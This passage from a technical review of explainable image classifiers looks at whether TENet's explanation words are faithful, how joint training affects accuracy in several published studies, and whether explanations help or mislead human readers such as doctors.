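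Cheah and colleagues also trained models on examples to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models learned to do this about as well, but they still largely failed to mention those insertions in their explanations. So the models had the information, but ordinary training didn't bring it into their explanations. Training with random insertions also did little or nothing to improve how well models reported the influence of a user's stated opinion.

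Neither method needs human-written reasons, because both take their target from the model's own behaviour. TENet's target for "striped", by contrast, is whether someone wrote "striped" in a caption. A faithful version would need a different target, such as whether removing the stripes lowers the score for the label.

### A decisive test for TENet

The same idea could show whether TENet's existing words are reasons. Because both of its heads are linear, the first part of the test needs only their weights. The smallest change to the features $h$ that lowers a word's logit by $d$ is

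$$h' = h - d\,\frac{w_{\text{word}}}{\lVert w_{\text{word}} \rVert^2}$$

and it lowers the label's logit by

$$d\,\frac{w_{\text{label}} \cdot w_{\text{word}}}{\lVert w_{\text{word}} \rVert^2}$$

In the original two-feature network, the weights are (6, 0) for "tie" and (0, 6) for "striped". Their dot product is 0, so lowering the logit for "striped" doesn't change the logit for "tie". With the other label head, the weights for "tie" are (2, 4), and the dot product is 24. Lowering the logit for "striped" by 6 then lowers the logit for "tie" by 6 × 24/36 = 4, the same drop as when the stripes feature went to 0.

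Anyone with a trained copy of TENet could do this for all 80,000 word-class pairs in use. They should compare each result with those for unrelated words, since two long lists of weights will nearly always overlap a little by chance. A clear overlap would show that the two heads use some of the same information, but the calculated change to the features might not correspond to any real photograph.

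The second part therefore has to use pictures. For each photograph with the label "tie" and the word "striped", an editor would make one copy with a plain tie of the same shape and average colour, and another with an equally large change somewhere else. TENet would then process all three. If removing the stripes lowers the logit for "tie" clearly more than the other edit does, the stripes contributed to the label. The logit is a better measure than the list of labels because TENet always outputs three labels, so "tie" could stay in the list even if its logit fell a lot.

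The editor should also remove things that TENet did not mention. As in the experiments by Cheah and colleagues, faithful words would name the things that affect the label and no others. Words that repeat a label, such as "tie", should not count, because removing the tie would remove both the word and the label.

Some of the words might reflect how the label was reached. TENet may well rely on snow to recognise skis, since the two often appear together in its training photographs. "Snow" would then be a faithful explanation of the label "skis".

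## What joint training does to classification accuracy

Training a network to produce explanation words changes the backbone that both heads share, so it can make the labels more or less accurate, whether or not the explanations are faithful. Rio-Torto and colleagues report a gain and conclude that explanations need not reduce accuracy, while people who prefer post-hoc methods see the possible loss as a reason to leave the classifier unchanged. Most of the published differences are small enough to be due to chance.

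### How a second task can help or hurt

If the nature reserve has only forty photographs of herons, a network trained on labels alone could classify them all correctly by memorising their backgrounds, which would not help it recognise a heron in a new photograph. Learning accidental details of the training data is called overfitting. If the network must also output "long neck" and "grey wings", it needs features that respond to necks and wings, and it can learn those from photographs of other species too. The label head can then use the same features.

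A second task can also get in the way. A small backbone may not have room for all the features that two heads need. The tasks may also pull the backbone in opposite directions. It is easiest to see this if the combined loss puts its adjustable weight on the words:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{words}}$$

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network, and training moves the weights a small step against it. Here there are two gradients for the backbone, $g_l$ from the labels and $g_w$ from the words. The angle $\theta$ between them shows whether the tasks agree:

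$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_l \cdot g_w}{\lVert g_l \rVert\,\lVert g_w \rVert}$$

If the angle between the two tasks' gradients is below 90°, a small step that helps one task also helps the other. Above 90°, the cosine is negative and a small step that helps one task sets the other back, which is called gradient conflict.

Suppose a backbone had only two weights, with $g_l = (2, 0)$ and $g_w = (-1, 2)$. The cosine is −2/(2 × 2.24) = −0.45, which is an angle of about 117°, so the gradients conflict. A step of size $\eta$ on the combined loss changes the label loss by roughly

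$$-\eta\,(g_l \cdot g_l + \lambda\, g_l \cdot g_w) = -\eta\,(4 - 2\lambda)$$

Without the explanation words ($\lambda = 0$), the label loss falls by $4\eta$. It falls half as fast with $\lambda = 1$, doesn't change with $\lambda = 2$, and rises with any larger value. The same conflict can therefore cause a minor delay or a serious problem, depending on the loss weight $\lambda$.

The angle between the label-loss gradient $g_l$ and the word-loss gradient $g_w$ does not show how much joint training reduces label accuracy. Measuring that reduction requires a comparison with a single-task baseline. At the minimum of the combined loss, $g_l + \lambda g_w = 0$, so the two gradients point in opposite directions unless both are zero, even if learning the words barely reduced label accuracy.

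### Fixed and learned loss weights

The simplest way to tune $\lambda$ is to train the network with several values and keep the one that does best on held-out images. This is slow because each value needs its own training run. Leaving $\lambda$ at 1 is easier, but it doesn't guarantee an even balance between the tasks. In TENet, for example, the balance also depends on the number of classes and words.

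Other methods adjust the loss weights during training. WeNLEX, the X-ray system by Rio-Torto and colleagues, replaces each loss $L$ with

$$\frac{L}{2s} + \log(1 + s)$$

where $s$ is a positive number that the program learns along with the network. The first term favours a large $s$, which shrinks the loss, and the second favours a small one. Setting the slope with respect to $s$ to zero gives the best value:

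$$s = \frac{L + \sqrt{L^2 + 8L}}{4}$$

A loss of 1 leads to $s = 1$ and a loss weight of 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. A loss of 0.1 leads to $s = 0.25$ and a loss weight of 2. The smaller loss gets four times the weight, which stops the larger one from dominating. But the formula does not account for how important each task is to the user, so a hospital that wants explanations only if the diagnoses stay equally accurate cannot use it to express that preference.

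*e-ViL* compared two ways of combining the two losses in e-UG, the system that answers questions about pictures and explains its answers. One was a plain sum, and the other gave more weight to the task whose loss was falling more slowly. The results differed too little to justify the extra complexity. This was one test on one collection, and Rio-Torto and colleagues report no similar comparison for WeNLEX, so there is little evidence that elaborate weighting produces better explaining classifiers than a sum with a well-chosen $\lambda$.

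### Skin lesions with nine loss weights

Codella and colleagues tested TED on photographs of skin lesions, using nine values of $\lambda$. The labels were melanoma, seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) and benign nevus (an ordinary mole), and the explanations were the 47 groups of similar-looking pictures. They used AlexNet, an early deep network for images, with shared lower layers and separate upper layers for the two tasks. They trained it on 1,600 pictures and tested it on 600.

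| Loss weight of the explanations | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.45% | – |
| 0.01 | 67.11% | 28.38% |
| 0.1 | 66.44% | 28.38% |
| 1 | 65.44% | 44.74% |
| 10 | 67.78% | 42.74% |
| 25 | 71.45% | 43.24% |
| 50 | 66.94% | 40.57% |
| 100 | 67.61% | 41.40% |
| 250 | 67.11% | 39.57% |
| 500 | 63.27% | 39.07% |

Joint training gave better label accuracy than training on labels alone only when the loss weight was 25. The other eight jointly trained networks did worse than the one trained on labels alone, although Codella and colleagues write that joint training beat the baselines. A loss weight of 1, which was best for explanations, lowered label accuracy by five points.

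The gain at 25 amounts to six pictures. With 600 test pictures, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence of a real improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 90 pictures that only one of the two networks got right. A six-picture lead would be a split of 48 to 42, and 90 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven more than half the time. The lead is also the best of nine attempts, and the scores at the settings on either side, 10 and 50, are both below the baseline. If 25 were a good setting, its neighbours would probably show some benefit too.

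The drops in accuracy aren't clear evidence of an effect either. With a loss weight of 0.01, the explanations had hardly any influence on the backbone, so the network should have performed much like the baseline, but it scored 3.3 points lower. Either training the same network twice can give results that far apart, or something else differed between the two set-ups. In both cases, we can't attribute a three-point drop at the other settings to the explanations.

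All the networks also had low accuracy. About 67% of the pictures in the whole collection show ordinary moles, so always answering "mole" would be right about 67% of the time if the test pictures have the same mix. Most of the jointly trained networks did no better than that.

Codella and colleagues got better results by using the groups differently. They trained a network to give similar features to pictures from the same group and different features to pictures with different diagnoses. The network then labelled each test picture from the training pictures with the most similar features. Depending on how many of these it used, it got 72.3% to 73.3% of the labels right, compared with 71.6% to 71.8% when trained only on the diagnoses. The groups may therefore contain information that helps with diagnosis, even if the network with two heads did not benefit from it. But the version trained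 with the groups got only about 34% of the explanations right.

The smell test had 69 molecules. A linear model that predicted only pleasantness sorted 34 of them correctly into three levels, and one that also predicted qualities like "musky" and "burnt" sorted 31 correctly. A difference of three molecules could easily be chance, but the second model's average error was also larger, at 11.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with 8.6.

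### Answers about photographs

*e-ViL* compared training with and without explanations for three systems on much larger collections. One of them, FME, is an older system meant to base its explanation on the same parts of the picture as its answer. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| System | Collection | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | VQA-X | 80.0 | 80.5 |
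| e-UG | e-SNLI-VE | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| e-UG | Visual Commonsense Reasoning | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| PJ-X | e-SNLI-VE | 69.7 | 69.2 |
| PJ-X | Visual Commonsense Reasoning | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| FME | e-SNLI-VE | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| FME | Visual Commonsense Reasoning | 35.7 | 48.9 |

Six of the seven scores went up. The paper suggests that explanations may act as "learning instructions" for the classifier, but says that confirming this would take more experiments. Five of the seven changes are half a point or less. On VQA-X, with 2,000 test questions, half a point is about ten questions.

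Ambsdorf later retrained e-UG with the published settings. It scored 77.5 on VQA-X, three points below the published figure, even though the training included the explanations. The five variants Ambsdorf built to study faithfulness scored between 79.5 and 80.2. Ambsdorf concludes that the small gains in *e-ViL* probably came from random variation between training runs.

Two of those variants support this conclusion more directly. Their text generators received only the predicted answer, or the answer and the question, and none of the classifier's features. The explanation loss therefore could not reach the classifier, which in effect learned from the answers alone. These variants scored 79.5 and 80.2 on VQA-X, averaging 79.8, while the four versions in which the explanation loss reached the classifier averaged 79.3. On e-SNLI-VE, both averages were 79.0. The variants are few, and Ambsdorf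 did not design them to test joint training, but they show no benefit from it.

FME's gain of 13 points on Visual Commonsense Reasoning is far too large to come from this kind of variation, but its starting point was suspiciously low. When trained on answers alone, FME scored only 35.7% on questions with four possible answers, where guessing scores 25%. The explanations may have taught it something about film scenes that the answers could not, though PJ-X started almost as low and gained only half a point.

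Another possibility is that FME's training on answers alone went wrong. Ambsdorf had a similar problem with e-UG, which scored 35.1 on the same collection instead of the published 69.8. An *e-ViL* researcher suggested that the published settings might have allowed too little text for both the question and its possible answers, but Ambsdorf could not confirm this before finishing the thesis. If one wrong setting can lower a score by 35 points, a 13-point gain in a single comparison isn't enough to show that the explanations helped.

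The older VQA-E collection is closer to TENet because its explanations resemble captions. The 2018 VQA-E paper reported that training a network on these explanations improved its answers. Many of the explanations did not support the answer, so if the gain was real, text can help a network learn without being a good explanation. Koh and colleagues' bird network, which predicted species and concepts side by side, also mislabelled slightly fewer birds than the one trained on labels alone. However, its concepts described the birds themselves, while many caption words describe the surroundings.

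The size of the collection with explanations also matters. VQA-X is small, and a much larger collection has questions and answers but no explanations. *e-ViL* notes that a classifier trained on the larger collection could get worse if joint training then made it overfit VQA-X. TENet avoids this problem because every COCO photograph has both labels and captions.

### Chest X-rays with few or many explanations

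Rio-Torto and colleagues trained the same kind of X-ray classifier in three ways and measured the AUC of each version. AUC is the percentage chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a finding than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 100.

| Training | Human-written explanations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | none | 65.13 |
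| Joint training, WeNLEX | 35 | 67.34 |
| Joint training, fully supervised | about 35,600 | 64.08 |

Joint training raised the score by 2.2 points in one case and lowered it by 1.1 in the other. Surprisingly, the version with a thousand times as many human explanations did worse. Rio-Torto and colleagues conclude from the gain that adding explanations does not have to reduce accuracy. The result supports this modest claim if the gain is real. But the fully supervised system, whose score fell, is closer to TENet because it also learned from a human-written target for each picture.

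Both changes could be due to chance. The test set has 502 X-rays, and the researchers report no AUC results from repeated training runs. If a finding appears in 100 of those X-rays, an AUC of 65 has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over ten findings probably only reduces the error to about a point.

Even if joint training reliably improved accuracy, the words might not be the cause. WeNLEX turns each explanation's embedding into a new picture and trains on how the classifier responds to it. This extra training could affect the backbone even if the embedding didn't correspond to readable text. Removing only the loss that makes the sentences resemble human ones could separate the two effects.

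### Real explanations against random words

Research on text has tested whether the content of an explanation matters. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to rate conversations from 1 to 5 on how natural the replies sounded, how complete they were and whether they stayed on topic. One version learned only the ratings, and the other also learned to write explanations for them. They report that the version trained with explanations had a lower test loss in all 18 comparisons, which covered the three qualities in each of six collections of conversations.

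They then replaced the explanations with random words. In one version, the words came from a dictionary. In another, they came from the vocabulary of all the real explanations, without stop words. This second version is sometimes described as shuffling, but it doesn't just reorder the words of each explanation. A conversation gets words that other explanations used, with no connection to its own rating. The table shows the squared error for naturalness after one pass through the training data, averaged over the six collections:

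| The model learned | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.0180 |
| Ratings and random words from the explanations' vocabulary | 0.0161 |
| Ratings and real explanations | 0.0125 |

Real explanations reduced the error by 30%, and random words from the explanations' vocabulary reduced it by 11%, so more than a third of the improvement did not require meaningful explanations. Random dictionary words helped less, and on three of the six collections the results were about the same as with no explanations, or slightly worse.

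Shah and colleagues think the random words work as regularisation, a term for anything that makes overfitting harder. Image researchers get a similar effect by adding noise to training pictures. The models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after the first pass, while those trained with explanations did not. Another possible cause is the balance of the losses. If the program averages its loss over every word it predicts, a rating followed by a hundred words counts for much less than a rating on its own, so the model may fit the training ratings less closely.

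Most of the gain depended on the real text, but not necessarily on the reasons in it. Explanations of how confident one could be in a rating worked about as well as explanations of why the rating was right. The first 25 to 50 words were enough for most of the benefit, and explanations tended to begin with an overall verdict on the conversation, so the model may have benefited mainly from seeing the rating again in words.

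These explanations also contained more information than a typical caption. COCO's caption writers had no label to explain, but here three AI models rated each conversation and explained their ratings. One of the three then merged all the explanations into a single text, which could include details missing from the final number, such as which part of a reply sounded scripted. Training on these explanations seems to have helped the model generalize. When it trained on film dialogue and then rated answers to shopping questions, explanations cut its squared error for naturalness from 0.0385 to 0.0162.

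### A fairer comparison, with speech

*Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons. Its systems use a person's speech to detect signs of dementia or, in most of the tests, a milder impairment. One head outputs the label and the other writes an explanation, such as that the speaker hesitates or struggles to find words. The training loss is the unweighted sum of the two heads' losses. The researchers trained every version five times from different random starting points, using the same split between training and test speakers.

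The experiments used two speech models, Kimi-Audio and SALMONN, and six tests. Joint training raised Kimi-Audio's average accuracy from 62.2% to 66.6%. Its accuracy rose on five tests and stayed level on the sixth. SALMONN's average barely changed, from 60.0% to 60.2%. Its accuracy rose from 81.5% to 88.2% on an English test where people describe a picture, so it must have fallen by about one point on average across the other five tests, which were in Chinese.

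SALMONN is an English-only model, which may explain the difference. Joint training also made its Chinese explanations much worse than training on explanations alone. On average across all six tests, the share of important terms it mentioned fell from 42% to 11%. A model that can hardly write Chinese may use much of its limited capacity trying to, which would hurt both tasks. Kimi-Audio handles both languages, and its explanations stayed about as good as before. Whether the extra task helps or hinders can therefore depend on the model.

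Repeating training five times reduces the effect of chance differences between runs, but not the uncertainty from having few test speakers. Four of the six tests used the same 52 people. In the best result from those four, Kimi-Audio was 63.8% accurate (95% confidence interval 52% to 75%). Google's Gemini generated the explanations from each recording and its correct label. Cui and colleagues suggest that learning to explain directed the models to the relevant features of speech, but they did not test random words in place of the explanations, so regularisation could account for some of the gain.

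Other recent work omits the labels-only baseline. *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model with two heads to predict, among other things, whether a patient will die within 30 or 90 days of leaving hospital. It compares this model with an untrained version that received only instructions, and with a small, older type of network. For 30-day mortality, the trained model's AUC was 85.86 and the small network's was 85.82. The results table has no row for the same language model trained on labels alone, so it doesn't show how much the explanations raised or lowered accuracy.

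Yoon and colleagues trained a language model only on labels to see what would happen to its writing. After the eleventh pass through the data, it produced almost nothing but gibberish, including long runs of "Pom Pom". This gives a different reason for joint training, since training only on labels can destroy a language model's existing ability to write. That reason doesn't apply to TENet, whose words head has no such ability before training.

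### The experiment TENet needs

In most of the image comparisons, accuracy changed by no more than two or three points in either direction, about as much as it changed when Ambsdorf retrained the same system. The clearest gains came from text and speech, where AI models wrote the explanations with a particular rating or label in view. TENet's captions don't have that advantage, and its training set is large enough that overfitting should be less of a problem. Joint training seems most likely to have a small effect on TENet's label accuracy, but these studies don't show whether that effect would be positive or negative.

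TENet's network and data are simple enough to settle the question directly. The experiment would train these versions:

| Training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Labels only | The baseline |
| Labels and caption words, with $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 | How the effect depends on the loss weight |
| Labels and words from a random other photograph's captions | The effect of any second task, even a meaningless one |
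| Labels and words from another photograph with the same labels | The effect of words that only reflect the labels |
| Labels and caption words, without the names of the classes | The effect of words that don't repeat a label |

The last three would use $\lambda = 1$, as TENet does. Exchanging whole lists of words between photographs removes only the words' connection with the picture. Each word stays as common as before, and words that often occur together, such as "snow" and "slope", stay together. A few photographs have a combination of labels that no other photograph shares, and these could exchange words with the closest match.

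A network that learns "cat" as both a label and a caption word gets extra training on recognising cats, so its labels might improve for a reason unrelated to explanation. Researchers should therefore remove class names from the caption words, along with close variants such as "cats" and "kitten".

Everything else should be the same for every version, including the backbone, the number of passes through the photographs and the set of random starting points. The baseline should get as many attempts at finding a good learning rate (the size of the training steps) as the joint versions. Otherwise a joint version might score higher only because it was tuned more. The researcher could set aside 5,000 training photographs for choosing settings and keep COCO's validation photographs for the final test.

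Nine versions with five runs each make 45 runs. TENet's label scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of

$$0.003 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.0019$$

or about 0.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect most differences of half a point or more. At a day or two per run, the whole experiment would take less than a quarter of the computing time that Sipper spent on preliminary experiments. Repeating it with the smaller backbone would double the cost, but would also test whether limited capacity is the problem. If it is, the words should do more harm to RegNet than to the much larger ResNet-50.

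TENet's own label score is a crude measure because the network has to name three objects even when there is only one. The researcher should add mean average precision, a standard score for multi-label classifiers. For each class, it ranks all the photographs by the probability the network gives that class, then measures how consistently those containing the object rank above the rest. It averages the results over the classes, so a rare object like a hairdryer counts as much as a person.

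If only the real caption words improve classification accuracy, the backbone must be learning something about the pictures from them that it doesn't learn from the labels. If words from a random photograph help just as much, the benefit is regularisation, and there are cheaper ways to get that than collecting captions. If words from a photograph with the same labels help just as much, the captions only repeat what the labels already provide. If the words lower accuracy when $\lambda$ is 1 but not when it is 0.1, the researcher should check how good the words still are at 0.1, because the explanations in the skin-lesion test were much worse at that setting.

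## Whether explanation words help the people who read them

Even if explanation words don't make a classifier less accurate, they are only worth having if they help readers. Readers may find the words convincing, be able to predict from them what the classifier will do, or make better decisions, and any of these can happen without the others.

The nature reserve's heron sentence is convincing, but a volunteer who relied on it would wrongly expect the network to recognise a heron on a lawn. If the network labelled a bittern (another long-necked bird) in the reeds as a heron and added the same sentence, a volunteer who didn't know the birds well might accept the mistake.

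### Whether people find the words convincing

*e-ViL* has the most thorough ratings of explanations for answers about pictures. Online workers first answered each question, and the researchers discarded their ratings if they got it wrong. The workers then judged whether the system's explanation and a human-written one each justified the answer, without knowing which was which. A "yes" scored 100, a "weak yes" 67, a "weak no" 33 and a "no" 0. Three workers rated each example, and there were 300 examples for each system and collection.

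| Source of the explanations | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | Visual Commonsense Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 59.2 |
| FME | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| People | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 |

Raters gave explanations from e-UG, the best system, an average score slightly above "weak yes". They marked 15.9% of its explanations as untrue to the image and 25.0% as not sufficiently justifying the answer. RVT came second even though its text generator used little information from the image, so an explanation can convince people with little connection to it.

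Human ratings are expensive, so many researchers use automatic text scores instead. Across 3,566 explanations, the best of ten such scores correlated at only 0.293 with the human ratings. METEOR, the score Barratt and Ambsdorf used, reached 0.288. A lead of a few METEOR points is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer an explanation.

*e-ViL* showed raters explanations only for questions the system had answered correctly, and counted every explanation of a wrong answer as a failure. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but it doesn't test the cases where a convincing explanation could do the most harm.

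### Whether people can predict the classifier

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. To test whether explanations help with this, researchers compare how often the observer predicts correctly with and without them. As with explain-predict, an explanation can pass by giving the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, therefore divide the explanations into two groups, according to whether the observer can work out the model's answer from the explanation alone. The final score is the average of the gains in the two groups:

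$$\text{LAS} = \frac{G_{\text{giveaway}} + G_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

In an invented example, 90 of 100 explanations give the answer away and raise the observer's accuracy by 25 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The plain average gain is 21.5 points, but the adjusted score is only 7.5.

Hase and colleagues worked with text, and used the language model T5 as the observer because people would have been too slow for large collections. They defend this choice with two experiments on people. T5 could get the answer from about 85% of the human-written explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues don't consider this a fault in itself, since good explanations often reveal the answer. But it makes the adjustment fragile, because the 3% of e-SNLI explanations that don't reveal the answer count for half the score.

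Rio-Torto and colleagues also used a model as the observer for WeNLEX, their X-ray system. CheXagent matched the classifier's decision 82.5% of the time from the X-ray alone, 88.8% with the post-hoc version's explanation added, and 90.5% from the explanation alone. It may have been recognising the name of the diagnosis in the text, which would not help a doctor understand how the classifier works. WeNLEX also writes explanations only for diagnoses that the classifier labels possible or definite. If CheXagent was asked only about those, it could have scored 100% by always answering "yes".

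Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested whether explanations helped 280 online workers predict an AI system's answers. In the harder version, each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs, and predicted the system's exact answer for each. Workers with no feedback got 21.3% right. Workers who saw the system's real answer after each of the first 50 photographs got 51.1% of the next 50 right. They could have made part of that gain without studying the photographs, because always giving the system's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.4%. Showing workers heat maps, or bars for the system's confidence, made no significant difference.

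The study didn't test explanation words, but they should also have to work better than the same alternative. The reserve's volunteers might learn about the reeds faster from fifty photographs with the network's labels than from sentences about necks and bills.

### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations improve the decisions of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions, which came in random order: the suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with a text explanation, and with both. The text came from a label-first system trained on explanations from radiology reports.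 The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they liked the text, and about 78% ranked the text-only system first or second out of four. They also estimated that the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the text-only one, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

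A little arithmetic shows how text can mislead people without lowering their overall accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of suggestions that are right, $a_r$ the share of right suggestions that people accept, and $a_w$ the share of wrong ones that they accept. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a_r + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

Suppose text makes people accept 3 percentage points more of the right suggestions and 7 points more of the wrong ones. With $p = 0.7$, accuracy changes by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. With $p = 0.95$, the same text raises accuracy by 2.5 points. The text would then look useful, but only because it makes people agree more often with a system that is usually right. They would still be worse at catching the system's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have a doctor check its suggestions.

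Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When a wrong suggestion came with a comparatively correct explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. This is a danger even if the text generator describes the X-ray well, because an accurate description of a cloudy area can accompany the wrong diagnosis.

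Bad heat maps, however, sometimes helped. When participants rightly rejected a suggestion, they found the heat map more useful the less correct it was. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray looks wrong, which is a warning. Bad text gave no such warning, perhaps because it was still fluent.

Combining text with a heat map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the suggestion, making participants 6.3 points more accurate than they were with no explanation. This benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though some of the study's other results did not. A hospital can't count on such a match, because it doesn't know in advance which suggestions are wrong.

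In this study, the AI only ever suggested that something was present, so all its errors were false alarms. The results therefore don't show whether text explanations would make doctors more likely to miss a disease that the AI had missed.

Wrong advice can mislead people even without an explanation. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% after correct AI advice and fell by 7% after incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that over-reliance and related biases appeared particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short. In one study it describes, explanations improved clinicians' performance overall, but the review also lists that study among those with signs of such biases. An average improvement can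 therefore hide harm in cases where the AI is wrong.

### Named features for skin cancer

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that are closer to a list of words. Their words-first system looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as "grey patterns" or "white lines", and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It shows the name of each feature and outlines the relevant part of the picture.

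The 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, diagnosed the same 15 pictures three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

| Support | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
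|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | – | – |
| Diagnosis | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanations | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis improved accuracy by about six points. The explanations added less than one point, which was not significant, but they raised participants' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so we can't conclude that the explanations caused over-reliance.

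When a participant and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the AI named the same features the participant had chosen earlier (a correlation of 0.23). This supports Codella and colleagues' expectation that people trust explanations that match their intuitions. There was no such effect for moles.

A follow-up study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a benefit from explanations. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures after seeing an AI's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same pictures at least two weeks later with the AI's explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

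Like TENet, the new system produced its outputs side by side, with one head for the diagnosis and another for the features. If the gain is real, the system's words helped readers even though nothing guaranteed that those words had determined the diagnosis.

But the dermatologists always saw the explanations second, and no comparison group saw the diagnosis alone twice, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from paying more attention the second time. The AI was also more accurate than the dermatologists, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its main test set, so anything that made them agree with it more often could have raised their scores. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report separately how often the dermatologists accepted its wrong diagnoses with and without explanations.

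### Short lists and fluent sentences

A list of words like TENet's may mislead people less than sentences do. A sentence such as "The cloudy area is consistent with pneumonia" asserts a connection between evidence and diagnosis, while the list "cloudy, lower, left" only gives words that readers can check separately. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may rely too much on language because it sounds assertive or human-like. A list sounds less assertive and less human, and an irrelevant word is easy to notice when no grammar connects it to the others.

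Readers may themselves connect the explanation words to the label. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues criticized heat maps because a doctor who finds a real sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will assume that the AI used it. Someone who sees "tie" and "striped" together may likewise assume that the stripes led to the label. A list of words also leaves out phrases such as "may represent", which radiologists use to show how sure they are.

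The length of the list may matter too. The follow-up on skin cancer showed only the feature that the AI was most confident about, while the first study showed all the features it had detected. Chanda and colleagues think the longer explanations may have confused people. This is only one possible reason for the follow-up's better result, because its AI was also more accurate and its users had fewer tasks. Still, the possibility counts against TENet's fixed output of ten words.

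None of these studies compares a list with a sentence for the same predictions, so they don't show whether lists mislead people less. TENet's labels would suit such a test poorly, because anyone who sees the photograph can already tell whether it shows a cat. Bird species would work better, with participants who know a little about birds but often need help identifying them.

Researchers could assign people at random to see the label alone, the label with a short list of explanation words, or the label with a sentence containing the same words. A fourth group would see the label with a list from another photograph that had the same label. The researchers would record how often each group accepted right and wrong labels. If people accepted more wrong labels with the sentence than with the list, the wording would be the cause, since the content was the same. If people accepted labels as often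 with the list from another photograph as with the real one, they would be responding to the presence of reasons and not to whether those reasons fit the picture.
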